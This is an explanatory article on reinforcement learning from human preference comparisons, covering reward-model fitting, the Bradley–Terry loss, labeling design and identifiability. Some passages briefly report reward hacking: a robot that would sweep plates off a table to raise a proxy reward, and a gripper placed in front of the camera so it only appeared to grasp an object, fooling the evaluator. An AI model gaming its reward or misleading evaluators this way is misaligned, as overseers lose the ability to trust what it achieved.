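# Learning a reward model from human judgements, in simulators and in real tasks

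## Why reward is learned from human judgements

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. At each step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings (a camera image, a set of joint angles, the screen of a video game) and responds with an action. In the standard setting it then receives a number, the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network, and a trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one run. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over its trajectories, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early reward count for more than late reward.

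The agent learns what its task is from the reward alone, so somebody has to write the rule that produces it. A video game already has such a rule, because it keeps score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives two tasks that don't, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg with a robot. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is far from clear how to express "the table is clean" in pixel values and joint positions. If the designer instead rewards something simpler that roughly tracks the goal, such as the share of bare tabletop in the camera image, the robot can learn to sweep the plates onto the floor, because training favours whatever raises the reward. The reward the designer actually wants optimised is called the true reward, and for a task like this nobody has written it down.

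A goal that is easy to recognise can be hard to write down as a formula. According to a footnote in OpenAI's 2017 announcement of this work, *Learning from human preferences*, the team spent two hours writing a formula to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. The formula multiplies a term for backward rotation by a weighted sum of the robot's height and two other measures of its movement. It worked, but the team found the result much less elegant than a backflip learned from about 900 answers by a human evaluator, who spent less than an hour on them and only had to recognise a backflip. This is a single comparison, and the people who ran it also judged the elegance.

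### Why people do not hand out the reward themselves

The simplest way to use a person's ability to tell good behaviour from bad would be to have them watch the agent and supply the reward at every step. Reinforcement learning theory allows this, but modern agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to watch and score. For example, Christiano and colleagues trained an agent on 4 million frames of the Atari racing game Enduro to teach it to keep level with the other cars. Their paid judges took three to five seconds to answer an average question. At three seconds a frame, one person would need more than 3,000 hours to score all 4 million frames.

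They used roughly 1,300 answers. A second neural network, the reward model, made this possible. They fitted it to the human answers, and it assigns a number to any behaviour, including behaviour that no person has looked at. The human answers train the reward model, which needs few examples, and the reward model's numbers train the agent's policy, which needs a great many. Across their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and they estimated that the method reduced the feedback needed by about three orders of magnitude. They also estimated that a day of training on an Atari game cost about $25 in rented computing, and that the 5,000 or so answers used in that training cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were so close, they saw diminishing returns in cutting the number of answers much further.

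Using a reward model to reduce human labelling assumes that a model fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand human judgements will also give sensible scores to the millions of steps people haven't judged.

### The loop

The method keeps two networks, the policy and the reward model, and runs three processes at once.

1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories. The reward model scores each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the sum of those predicted rewards.
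2. A program cuts pairs of short clips, one to two seconds long, out of the trajectories and shows them to a person. The person marks one clip as better, or marks the two as equally good, or says that they can't compare them. One such question is a query.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the answers collected so far, so that the clips people preferred tend to receive the higher total. (The formula comes in the next section.)

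The policy generates trajectories, people compare them, and their comparisons train the reward model, whose updated parameters are then used to score the policy's behaviour. These processes run asynchronously, so the policy's training continues while a person is making a comparison. The person never has to give a numerical score, and the policy receives only the reward model's scores, not the person's answers.

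Under this arrangement, the reward keeps changing while the policy trains on it. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient methods, training algorithms that work fairly well with a changing reward. The agent starts out acting at random, so the first comparisons are between clips of aimless movement. If the policy trains on a reward model fitted to almost no data, it may learn bad behaviour that later training never corrects. In the Atari games, the researchers trained the reward model on those first comparisons before they started training the policy.

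The loop lets the questions change as the robot's behaviour changes. In the backflip case, a person at first can say only which of two twitches looks more like the start of a flip. Once the robot can nearly flip, the clips show near-flips, and the answers begin to separate a clean landing from a fall. Asking people for judgements throughout training, about what the current policy does, is called online data collection. In offline collection, researchers gather every judgement before the policy trains. Christiano and colleagues tried something close to offline collection, with queries only from the beginning of training, and got some bizarre behaviour.

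### Judging compared with demonstrating

Two older approaches also avoid a hand-written reward, and both start from a recording of a person performing the task. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy the recorded behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the recording and then trains an agent on it. As *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes it, inverse reinforcement learning first guesses a reward function and computes the best policy for that guess. It then revises the guess so that the expert's trajectory scores higher than every policy computed so far, and repeats the process until the agent's behaviour is close enough to the expert's.

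The demonstration therefore gets the highest score by construction. Learning from judgements avoids this limit because the agent produces all the trajectories and the person only says which is better, so the person can prefer a run they could never have performed. OpenAI described the performance of some of its agents as "sometimes superhuman" in the environments it tested. In its post, OpenAI concedes that the method is still limited by the evaluator's sense of what looks right. In its example, a robot that should have grasped an object instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

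There are also tasks that people cannot demonstrate. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, mention machines with too many moving parts for a simple set of controls, and helicopter piloting, where the teacher would first have to become a pilot. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, point out that the designer of a robot swarm knows what the swarm should achieve but usually doesn't know what each robot should do to achieve it. They compare this to designing an ant's behaviour so that the colony gets its work done. The designer can still watch two attempts by the swarm and pick the better one. The robots can physically do anything they show in these attempts, but they may not be able to copy a human demonstration, since people and robots rarely move in the same ways.

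A good demonstration is worth a lot when it exists, though. A comparison between two runs yields about one bit of information and a full trajectory yields far more. In the 2012 tests by Akrour and colleagues, inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy for a simulated course of cancer treatment on its second round, while their preference method needed about 15. On a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley the figures were 7 and 15. So the case for judgements is strongest where demonstrations are unavailable or poor, and the robot with the egg may not belong there, since most people can scramble an egg. (Whether they can do it through a robot's arm is another matter.)

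### Work before 2017

Agents were learning from human judgements before 2017. In Knox and Stone's system, TAMER, a trainer watches the agent live and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program fits a model of the trainer's ratings and always takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Unlike a reinforcement learner, it does not add up future ratings, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered a move's long-run effects before pressing the key. This makes learning fast. When nine people trained agents to play Tetris, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game, while the best competing method in Knox and Stone's table cleared five at that stage. The best of the competing methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but it needed thousands of games to get there. TAMER suits tasks that an agent can learn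 in one sitting while somebody watches.

Akrour and colleagues replaced ratings with rankings. In their 2012 version, the robot performs a complete run and the expert says whether it beats the best run so far. The program groups sensor-and-motor states automatically, scores each run by weighting the time the robot spends in each group, and fits the weights to the rankings. A couple of dozen rankings were enough for a competent policy on their two test problems. They also noted a weakness in ranking whole runs, which is that an expert may like or dislike a run because of some fragment of it. The same year, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) asked the expert to compare pairs of short runs from the same starting state, most of them only ten or twenty steps long. They assume that the expert has a target policy in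 mind and prefers whichever run looks more like it, and they infer that policy directly, without a reward model. The method recovered the target policy on four simulated benchmarks. Both groups used a program in place of a human expert in their tests.

Christiano and colleagues say that they follow the basic approach of Akrour's group and take their form of question from Wilson's. They worked at a larger scale and used many real people as judges. The earlier preference methods used linear scoring rules or simple policies on small problems. The 2017 work used deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and on Atari games played from screen images. The researchers also dropped Wilson's requirement that both clips start from the same state. This makes the comparisons harder to interpret but allows any two clips of recent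 behaviour to form a query. Because the clips were short, the researchers could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group for less than ten times the human time. Most of the judges were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and knew nothing about the algorithm.

### Why the research began in simulators

A simulator can generate experience much faster than real time. The backflip policy accumulated about 70 hours of practice while the evaluator gave less than an hour of attention. A physical robot would have needed nearly three days of nonstop practice to do the same.

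In a simulator, researchers can also check a learned policy against the true reward, which most real tasks don't allow. They take a game or a robot exercise that already has a reward, hide that reward from the agent, train the agent on human answers, and then score the finished policy on the hidden reward. They can compare the result with that of an agent trained on the true reward. Because the true reward is known, a program can also answer the queries in a person's place by always preferring the clip with the higher total reward. Such a program, called a synthetic oracle, lets researchers repeat experiments with almost no effort. Akrour and colleagues averaged their 2012 results over 101 runs. In the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, each curve for synthetic answers averages five runs, while each curve for real human answers is a single run. The most precise measurements in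 this literature therefore tend to come from experiments that use synthetic answers.

It is less clear how far the results of these checks apply to tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The checks require a reward that someone could write down, and the rewards in the simulated robot tasks are simple, mostly linear functions of distances, positions and velocities. Recovering such a function does not show that a reward model can learn what counts as a clean table. For goals without a written reward, such as the backflip, Christiano and colleagues could only watch the result and publish the videos, and they had given the feedback for those behaviours themselves.

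Akrour and colleagues set out to avoid simulators. In their 2011 paper, they argue that simulating a swarm of robots takes too much computation as the swarm grows, and that the simulation would be inaccurate anyway because manufacturing tolerances make real robots differ from one another. They still tested the method in a simulator, with a program standing in for the expert, to make the experiments reproducible. In the later *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag also tried the approach on a small physical robot called the e-puck.

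## Fitting a reward model to comparisons

To learn a reward for every step from people's choices between clips, researchers assume a formula for how the probability of each choice depends on the rewards. Training then searches for the reward model under which the choices people made are most probable.

### From two clips to a probability

Take two clips, A and B, each 25 steps long. The reward model predicts a reward for every step, and adding these up gives each clip a total, R(A) or R(B). Christiano and colleagues leave the discount factor γ out of this sum, which amounts to assuming that the person doesn't mind when in the clip something good happens. The probability that the person prefers A is then

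P(A) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, as the right-hand form shows. It is one half when the totals are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) traces the wider family of choice models back to Thurstone's work of 1927. The Bradley–Terry model is still a standard assumption in work on language models, although *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) notes that it can be limiting.

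The formula follows from simple assumptions about human error. Suppose that the person estimates each clip's total slightly inaccurately and picks the clip with the higher estimate, and that the error in the difference follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a scale parameter s that sets its width. The probability of choosing A is then 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))/s)]. Setting s to 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows.

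### The loss, with numbers

Christiano and colleagues store each answer as a pair of weights, (μ(A), μ(B)). A preference for A becomes (1, 0), a preference for B becomes (0, 1), and a tie becomes (½, ½). When the person can't compare the clips, the researchers leave the pair out of the dataset. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one answer is

loss = −[μ(A) log P(A) + μ(B) log P(B)]

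and which they add up over the whole dataset. The logarithms are natural ones.

Suppose the totals are 2 for A and 1 for B. The difference is 1, so the model gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. If the person chooses A, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the person chooses B, it is −log 0.269 = 1.313. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.813. The loss for a tie reaches its minimum, log 2 = 0.693, only when the totals are equal, so training on ties moves the totals of the two clips closer together.

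Training lowers the loss through many small adjustments to the network's weights. Each answer changes the difference between the totals with a strength equal to the gap between the answer, counted as 1 for A and 0 for B, and the predicted probability of A. At a predicted probability of 0.731, an answer of A widens the difference with a strength of 1 − 0.731 = 0.269, while an answer of B narrows it with a strength of 0.731, so surprising answers change the reward model more than expected ones.

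Each comparison pushes the predicted rewards of all steps in a clip equally, because the model adds them with equal weight. A single comparison therefore doesn't show which moment made the clip better. This becomes clear only over many comparisons, as moments that are common in preferred clips and rare in rejected ones gradually get higher predicted rewards.

Ties also affect how to interpret the loss. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) compared their reward models' training loss with the lowest loss possible given the share of ties in the data. In games where points are rare, such as Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, many pairs of clips contained no reward at all, so this minimum was high, and the loss came fairly close to it. In Hero, Q*bert and Seaquest, the loss stayed 50% to 100% above the minimum. In Enduro,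 it was more than four times the minimum, yet the agent learned to play well.

The researchers attribute the Enduro result to the game's scoring. Points accumulate with the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a single point, and the synthetic oracle still marks the higher-scoring one as better. The reward model missed many of these small differences but detected important events such as crashes. A high loss can therefore come from pairs that hardly matter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model instead by how often it predicts the preferred option in pairs it wasn't trained on, whether its probabilities match the observed frequencies, and how a policy trained on it behaves.

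### Allowing for careless answers

Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, mistakes become almost impossible once the totals are far apart. Christiano and colleagues expected people to go on making some mistakes however obvious the right answer is. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of the random answers favour A, so the probability becomes

P′(A) = 0.9 P(A) + 0.05

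In the example, the allowance lowers 0.731 only slightly, to 0.708. It matters much more for pairs whose totals are far apart. The table gives the loss when A has the higher total but the person chooses B.

| R(A) − R(B) | P(A), plain | Loss if the person chooses B | P′(A), with allowance | Loss if the person chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.313 | 0.708 | 1.231 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 5.007 | 0.944 | 2.882 |
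| 10 | 0.99995 | 10.000 | 0.950 | 2.995 |

In the plain version, the loss from a wrong key press grows without limit as the totals move apart. That answer keeps pulling the totals together with a strength close to 1, however many other answers support the gap. With the allowance, the loss never exceeds −log 0.05, or about 3. The pull falls below 0.001 when the totals differ by 10, so one slip can no longer compress a large, well-supported difference in reward.

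This protection has a cost. If the reward model is badly wrong about a pair, a person's correct answer also looks like a slip, and the formula gives it just as little weight. Correcting a confident error then takes other pairs on which the model is less sure. The size of the allowance seems reasonable, if slightly low. A 10% chance of a random answer implies a 5% chance of a wrong one on an obvious pair, while Ibarz and colleagues observed mistakes in 5% to 10% of their human annotators' answers. (Whether people otherwise answer as the formula assumes is a matter for the next section.)

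### Choosing among four options

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to judge short continuations or summaries of a passage. Reading the passage can take longer than choosing between candidates, so the researchers showed four at a time to let people compare more options after one reading. The reward model r(x, y) scores a whole text y given the passage x, so there are no step rewards to add up.

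The formula extends directly. If the person picks option b, its probability under the reward model is

P(b) = exp(r(x, y_b)) / [exp(r(x, y₀)) + exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) + exp(r(x, y₃))]

This function is called the softmax, and with two options it is the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which sum to 12.11, so the option with the highest score has a probability of 0.61. The loss is 0.49 if the person picks that option and 1.49 if they pick the option with a score of 1. A reward model that gave all four options the same score would have a loss of log 4 = 1.39 whichever option the person picked.

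Ziegler and colleagues print the loss as the average of log P(b), without a minus sign. This average is a log-likelihood, which training should maximise, so an implementation should minimise the negative of this average.

Choosing the best of four options shows that it beat the other three, but doesn't show how those three rank. The choice therefore provides less information than a full ranking, but it can provide up to two bits, compared with at most one for a choice between two options.

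### Safeguards for small datasets

A few thousand answers are very little data for a neural network. The Atari reward model takes in four stacked screen images of 84 by 84 pixels and passes them through four layers that detect visual patterns and one that combines them. Such a network can overfit, meaning it lowers its loss on the training pairs by memorising them but gets no better at predicting new answers. Christiano and colleagues took several measures against overfitting because their early experiments suggested that these measures helped.

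The researchers trained an ensemble of three reward models. They trained each model on a dataset as large as the original, sampled with replacement from the recorded answers, so some answers appeared more than once and others not at all. The three models make partly different errors, and averaging their predictions cancels some of them. The researchers normalised each model's output before averaging so that the model with the largest numbers would not dominate. They also used the disagreement between the models to choose queries. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble because it slowed down the reward model's updates and picked no better queries than random sampling did.

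For each model, the researchers also held back a fraction 1/e of the data, about 37%, as a validation set. The loss on these pairs measures how well the model predicts answers it hasn't trained on. It is also used to adjust L2 regularisation, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared network weights, which discourages memorising. Ibarz and colleagues raise the penalty when the validation loss is more than 50% above the training loss, a sign of overfitting. They lower it when the difference is under 10%, since the network can then safely fit the data more closely.

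The penalty on large weights is useful even when the answers contain no mistakes. If a reward model already ranks every pair correctly, doubling all its rewards makes every answer more probable under the model. Without the penalty, the loss would therefore keep falling as the rewards grew without limit. Ibarz and colleagues added a second penalty, on the square of the predicted rewards, which pulls predictions towards zero unless the answers support something else.

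They also added random noise of amplitude 0.1 to the images, in which brightness runs from 0 to 1, so that the network could not rely on the exact values of a few pixels. For a similar purpose, they used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

Ibarz and colleagues normalise the reward model's output because, they report, deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of the reward. Every 100,000 agent steps, they shift and rescale the predicted rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 across the recorded clips. They found the value 0.05 by experiment. Christiano and colleagues used the same standard deviation for Atari and a standard deviation of 1 for the simulated robots.

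Ziegler and colleagues used a different safeguard. Their reward model starts as a copy of a pretrained language model with a new, randomly initialised final layer, so it doesn't have to learn language from the human answers. They trained it on those answers in a single pass, with dropout turned off. Whenever they collected more answers and retrained, they started again from the original language model and made one pass through all the answers. Ibarz and colleagues had no pretrained network to start from. After every 100,000 agent steps, they trained on 100,000 pairs drawn from a store of a few thousand, so their network saw the same answers many times, which helps explain all the other precautions.

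Noisier answers may need stronger measures. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) splits the reward model into two parts. An encoder turns each situation and action into a probability distribution over a set of internal variables, and a decoder turns a sample from that distribution into a reward. An extra penalty keeps these distributions close to a fixed bell curve, and the researchers gave it 100 times the weight of the preference loss. They had not expected such a large weight to work, but it was crucial to the results. The penalty squeezes the rewards into a narrow range, so contradictory answers cause smaller swings.

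For each task, Xue and colleagues simulated 100 annotators, who gave wrong answers up to 20% of the time. They report that their method recovered the performance of an existing algorithm, PEBBLE, on all the robot tasks they tried. However, all 100 annotators worked from the same true reward, so the test shows that the method can handle annotators who make mistakes, but not whether it can handle annotators who want different things.

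### Why the reward model and the policy stay separate

The policy and the reward model take the same images or text as input, so one network might be able to do both jobs. Ziegler and colleagues thought a shared network would save computation, and that training the policy might also improve the reward model, perhaps enough to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses.

They tried several times to use one shared network for the reward model and the policy, but could not make it work, which they blamed on the imbalance in the data. The reward model had at most 60,000 human answers, while the policy trained on 2 million episodes. To keep a shared network good at predicting human answers throughout policy training, they would have had to train it on the same answers many times, and it would have overfitted to them. They therefore trained two separate networks that started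 from the same language model.

Ibarz and colleagues met a similar problem in Atari, where the policy and the reward model must both learn visual features from scratch. Sharing weights between them, or copying weights from the policy to the reward model, destabilised training. Both teams report only that their own attempts failed, but those attempts used different kinds of data and different learning algorithms, so the difficulty was not specific to one set-up.

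### What comparisons cannot determine

Even a perfect fit to unlimited data does not fully determine the reward. In the example with totals of 2 and 1, each clip has 25 steps, so adding 0.1 to the reward of every step raises the totals to 4.5 and 3.5. The difference is still 1, and the probability is still 0.731. Any constant added to every step cancels between clips of equal length. Because the comparisons cannot determine this constant, Christiano and colleagues shift the predicted rewards to a mean of zero.

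Comparisons determine the scale of the reward only if the noise level is fixed. Doubling every reward in the example gives totals of 4 and 2 and raises the probability from 0.731 to 0.881, so the two reward functions can be distinguished from people's answers if the formula fixes the noise at s = 1. But if people are twice as noisy, with s = 2, the doubled rewards give 0.731 again. A large difference in learned reward may therefore mean that people care strongly about the difference, or only that they answer consistently.

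Occasional mistakes in the answers help a model learn how much the rewards of two clips differ. A person who never errs always prefers a clip with reward 11 to one with reward 10, and always prefers 100 to 10. Ibarz and colleagues point out that both pairs therefore receive the same label, so a model can learn the difference in size only from pairs that happen to link the clips through intermediate rewards. A person who makes mistakes would sometimes choose 10 over 11 but almost never 10 over 100, so a model can use the frequency of mistakes to estimate how far apart the rewards are. For answers without mistakes, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* fits the reward model by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, instead of using the Bradley–Terry formula.

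The choice of clips to compare also matters. In the simplest case, where each item in a fixed list has its own score, the best-fitting scores are unique up to a constant only if chains of comparisons connect all the items. *ResponseRank* (2025) extends this point to neural reward models, whose scores can be meaningfully compared only between items connected by similar training comparisons. If people compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, their answers don't determine whether a good poem should outscore a good recipe.

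There may also be no reward function that reproduces the answers. The Bradley–Terry formula implies that if A beats B 73.1% of the time and B beats C 73.1% of the time, A must beat C 88.1% of the time, because the differences in reward add up. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the general condition that the log-odds must sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. People can easily violate it, for instance by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Meeting the condition doesn't show that the reward is the right one, either. A habitual preference for concise answers or familiar formats can satisfy it, and the fitted reward then includes that preference.

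### Which ambiguities matter

An agent needs only a reward that leads to the right behaviour, and many different reward functions have the same best policy. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) therefore treat ambiguity about the reward as harmless if all the reward functions that would produce the same data also share the same best policies. Their proofs assume a finite environment, unlimited data and people who answer exactly as the formula predicts, so the results describe the most that comparisons could reveal.

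One harmless change is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Over a whole trajectory, each later state's number is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The total reward of every route from s₀ changes by the same amount, so the best route stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this holds in every environment. If people compared only complete runs from possible starting states, their answers would leave some shaping of this kind undetermined, but the best policy would not change.

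Adding a constant to every step's reward is a special case of shaping in which Φ is the same number everywhere. It is harmless as long as the agent cannot affect how long a run lasts. Otherwise it can change the best policy, because shaping requires Φ to be zero in any state that ends the run, and a nonzero constant Φ is not. In a maze where every step gives a reward of −1 and the run ends at the exit, the best policy is to leave quickly. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes it 1, so the best policy is never to leave. Comparisons between equally long clips from inside the maze cannot distinguish the two rewards.

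*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) identifies this as a general problem for tasks whose runs vary in length. In its small test worlds, fitting rewards to summed totals failed catastrophically without a correction, with both human and synthetic answers. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length runs from their tasks because the end of a run can reveal information about the task, and this also avoided the problem.

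In theory, comparisons could also determine the additive constant. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy Bradley–Terry answers about clips of every length determine the reward of every step that can occur. Their comparisons include ones between a single step and an empty clip, which amount to asking whether the step is better than nothing. Christiano and colleagues used clips of equal length, so they never asked this question.

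Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the scale of the reward doesn't affect which policy is best. Scale can still matter when the reward is combined with another term. Ziegler and colleagues subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the original language model, and doubling the reward then has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty. Noiseless comparisons can leave more than the scale undetermined, because they sometimes show only the order of outcomes. Suppose an agent must choose between a certain reward of 10 and an even chance of 0 or some larger prize. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 5.5 on average and the agent should refuse it. If the prize is 100, the gamble is worth 50 and the agent should take it, although the order of the outcomes is the same. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy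 comparisons suffice for finding the best policy in a fixed environment, while noiseless ones may not when outcomes are uncertain.

An ambiguity in the learned reward that is harmless in one environment can be harmful in another. Comparisons don't determine the reward for events that never happen in training. If a simulated robot cannot tip over, its reward for tipping over can take any value without affecting its behaviour in the simulator. A physical robot that can tip over will act on that value, which depends only on how the network extrapolates. Comparisons also leave a constant in the reward undetermined, which causes similar trouble when a reward learned on fixed-length runs is used in a task that the agent can end early.

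Skalse and colleagues also found an ambiguity that affects many demonstrations. Suppose pulling a lever leads to outcome X or Y with equal probability. An expert who chooses by average reward behaves the same way whether X and Y are worth 1 each, or 10 and −8. If the lever in the new environment always leads to X, pulling it is worth 1 under the first reward and 10 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a data source with this ambiguity puts essentially no constraint on the learned reward wherever the new environment responds differently to the agent's actions. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

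Comparisons of clips avoid this problem in principle, because the person sees which outcome occurred and can judge it directly. For the ambiguities that remain, Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in several environments, since an event that is impossible in one may occur in another.

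## What people are asked, and how their answers depart from the model

The Bradley–Terry formula treats an answer as a noisy choice between two clips. People can also pick the best of several options, give a mark out of ten, push a robot's arm onto a better path, or demonstrate the task themselves. These answers differ in how much they reveal about the reward, how much effort they take, and how much researchers have to assume to interpret them.

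### Every answer as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, cover many kinds of answer with a single formula. They treat each answer as a choice from a set of options, made by someone who tends to pick options with a high reward but sometimes doesn't. To apply the formula, a researcher has to specify the set of options and a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour, because only behaviour has a reward. They call this rule the grounding function, ψ. The probability that the person chooses option c is

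P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all the options c′, and r(ψ(c)) is the total reward of the behaviour that c stands for. The number β describes how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best option. With two clips as the options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. With four texts, it is the softmax that Ziegler and colleagues used.

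The formula is most useful when nobody has listed the options. Suppose a person switches a robot off in the middle of a movement, when they could have done nothing. Doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot was about to complete, and switching it off stands for the movement so far followed by standing still. The person's choice then becomes an ordinary comparison between two trajectories, and the robot can infer that its plan had a lower reward than standing still.

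Corrections need a more elaborate grounding. When a person pushes a robot's arm, they choose from all the pushes they could have given at that moment. The robot turns the push into a trajectory by smoothly bending its planned path to pass through the new position, while keeping the same start and end points. The push therefore also carries information about the path just before and after that moment.

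A demonstration conveys so much because the person chooses it from all the trajectories they could have performed. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which a robot has to reach a goal near a rug. The unknown reward has three weights, one each for staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. Comparing two paths that both end at the goal can show that walking on the rug is bad, but it shows nothing about the goal. A demonstration also shows that the goal is worth reaching, because the demonstrator could have gone somewhere else.

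| Form of question | Options | What an answer conveys | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two clips | The two clips | At most 1 bit | Little information per answer |
| Pick the best of four | The four candidates | At most 2 bits | The person has to study all four and weigh their flaws |
| Rate from 1 to 10 | Ten numbers | At most 3.3 bits | People use the scale differently, and their use of it changes |
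| Correct the robot | Every push the person could have given | Which nearby paths are better than the planned one | Researchers have to guess what the push means for the rest of the path |
| Demonstrate the task | Every trajectory the person could have performed | How one trajectory compares with all the others | The person must be able to do the task |

With demonstrations, researchers also can't observe which options the person had, and may assume the wrong set. Suppose a demonstrator takes the long way round a table because the robot's arm can't reach across it. A program that assumes the short way was available will infer that the person dislikes it. Comparisons avoid this problem because the person chooses only between the clips on the screen.

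The formula also lets researchers combine different kinds of answer. Each answer has a probability under any candidate reward, and if the answers are independent given the reward, researchers can multiply these probabilities. Jeon and colleagues ran experiments in which a program chose the kind of question predicted to be most informative. They found that demonstrations were best at the start, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. Ibarz and colleagues had already chosen this order by hand for their Atari agents.

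### Why comparisons displaced ratings

A score out of ten can carry more than three times as much information as a comparison, and Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers for such scores in an early version of their language project. One problem was that two good labelers often used the scale differently, ranking texts in roughly the same order but giving them different scores. The researchers had to normalise the scores before combining them, and even then the relation between two labelers' scales was noisy.

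The marks also drifted during training, because labelers got used to the changing policy's new texts and adjusted their standards. A reward model fitted to all the marks would then be trained on different numbers for texts of the same quality, depending on when somebody had rated them. Jeon and colleagues describe a similar effect in robot training, where studies have found that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. Jeon and colleagues therefore interpret a punishment as a comparison between what the robot did and what the person expected. Comparisons between two clips on the same screen are less affected by drift, because the person judges both clips by the same standard.

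Ratings also made careless work harder to detect. Scale AI, the company that supplied the labelers, mixed the real questions with test questions on which several trusted labelers had agreed, and it removed freelancers who did badly on them. When most ratings were 7 or 8, careless labelers could pass these tests with simple strategies.

Christiano and colleagues had reached the same conclusion with video clips. They found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the simulated robot tasks and on goals without a written reward, such as the backflip. They report this from experience and give no figures.

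They tested whether comparisons lose useful information by having a synthetic oracle report the exact total reward of each clip. These ratings had no drift and no differences between raters, but on the robot tasks, reward models fitted to comparisons still worked much better. This is probably because the size of the rewards varied widely, which makes the exact totals hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, the two kinds of answer gave clearly different results, but neither was consistently better. Ziegler and colleagues also found comparisons almost as useful as numbers in tests on synthetic tasks.

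So comparisons lose little in these tests, and they are easier for people to answer consistently. But they don't record how strongly a person prefers one option, which matters when people disagree.

### How much to show in one question

The length of the clips affects how long a comparison takes and how useful it is. Christiano and colleagues found that with very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. With longer clips, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which this proportional growth held, the one-to-two-second clips described earlier.

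Longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip and significantly less helpful per frame. This makes sense because a longer clip is more likely to show the person a difference worth judging, but an answer carries at most one bit however long the clips are, so that bit is spread over more frames. The researchers also tried comparing single frames on the robot tasks, but they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results.

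In the Atari games, longer clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context. The researchers suspect that short Q*bert clips were confusing, and that this may be why their agent never got past the first level when it learned from real people. The right clip length therefore depends on how long people need to see what the agent is trying to do.

### How often people agree

To measure how consistent their labelers were, Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of the questions to five labelers, and two of the researchers later answered 100 of these questions themselves. In the sentiment task, people chose the most positive of four continuations of a story. In the TL;DR task, they chose the best of four summaries of a Reddit post. The table shows how often two people picked the same option.

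| Who is compared | Sentiment | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

(The main text of the paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, but in its appendix these figures belong to pairs of labelers.)

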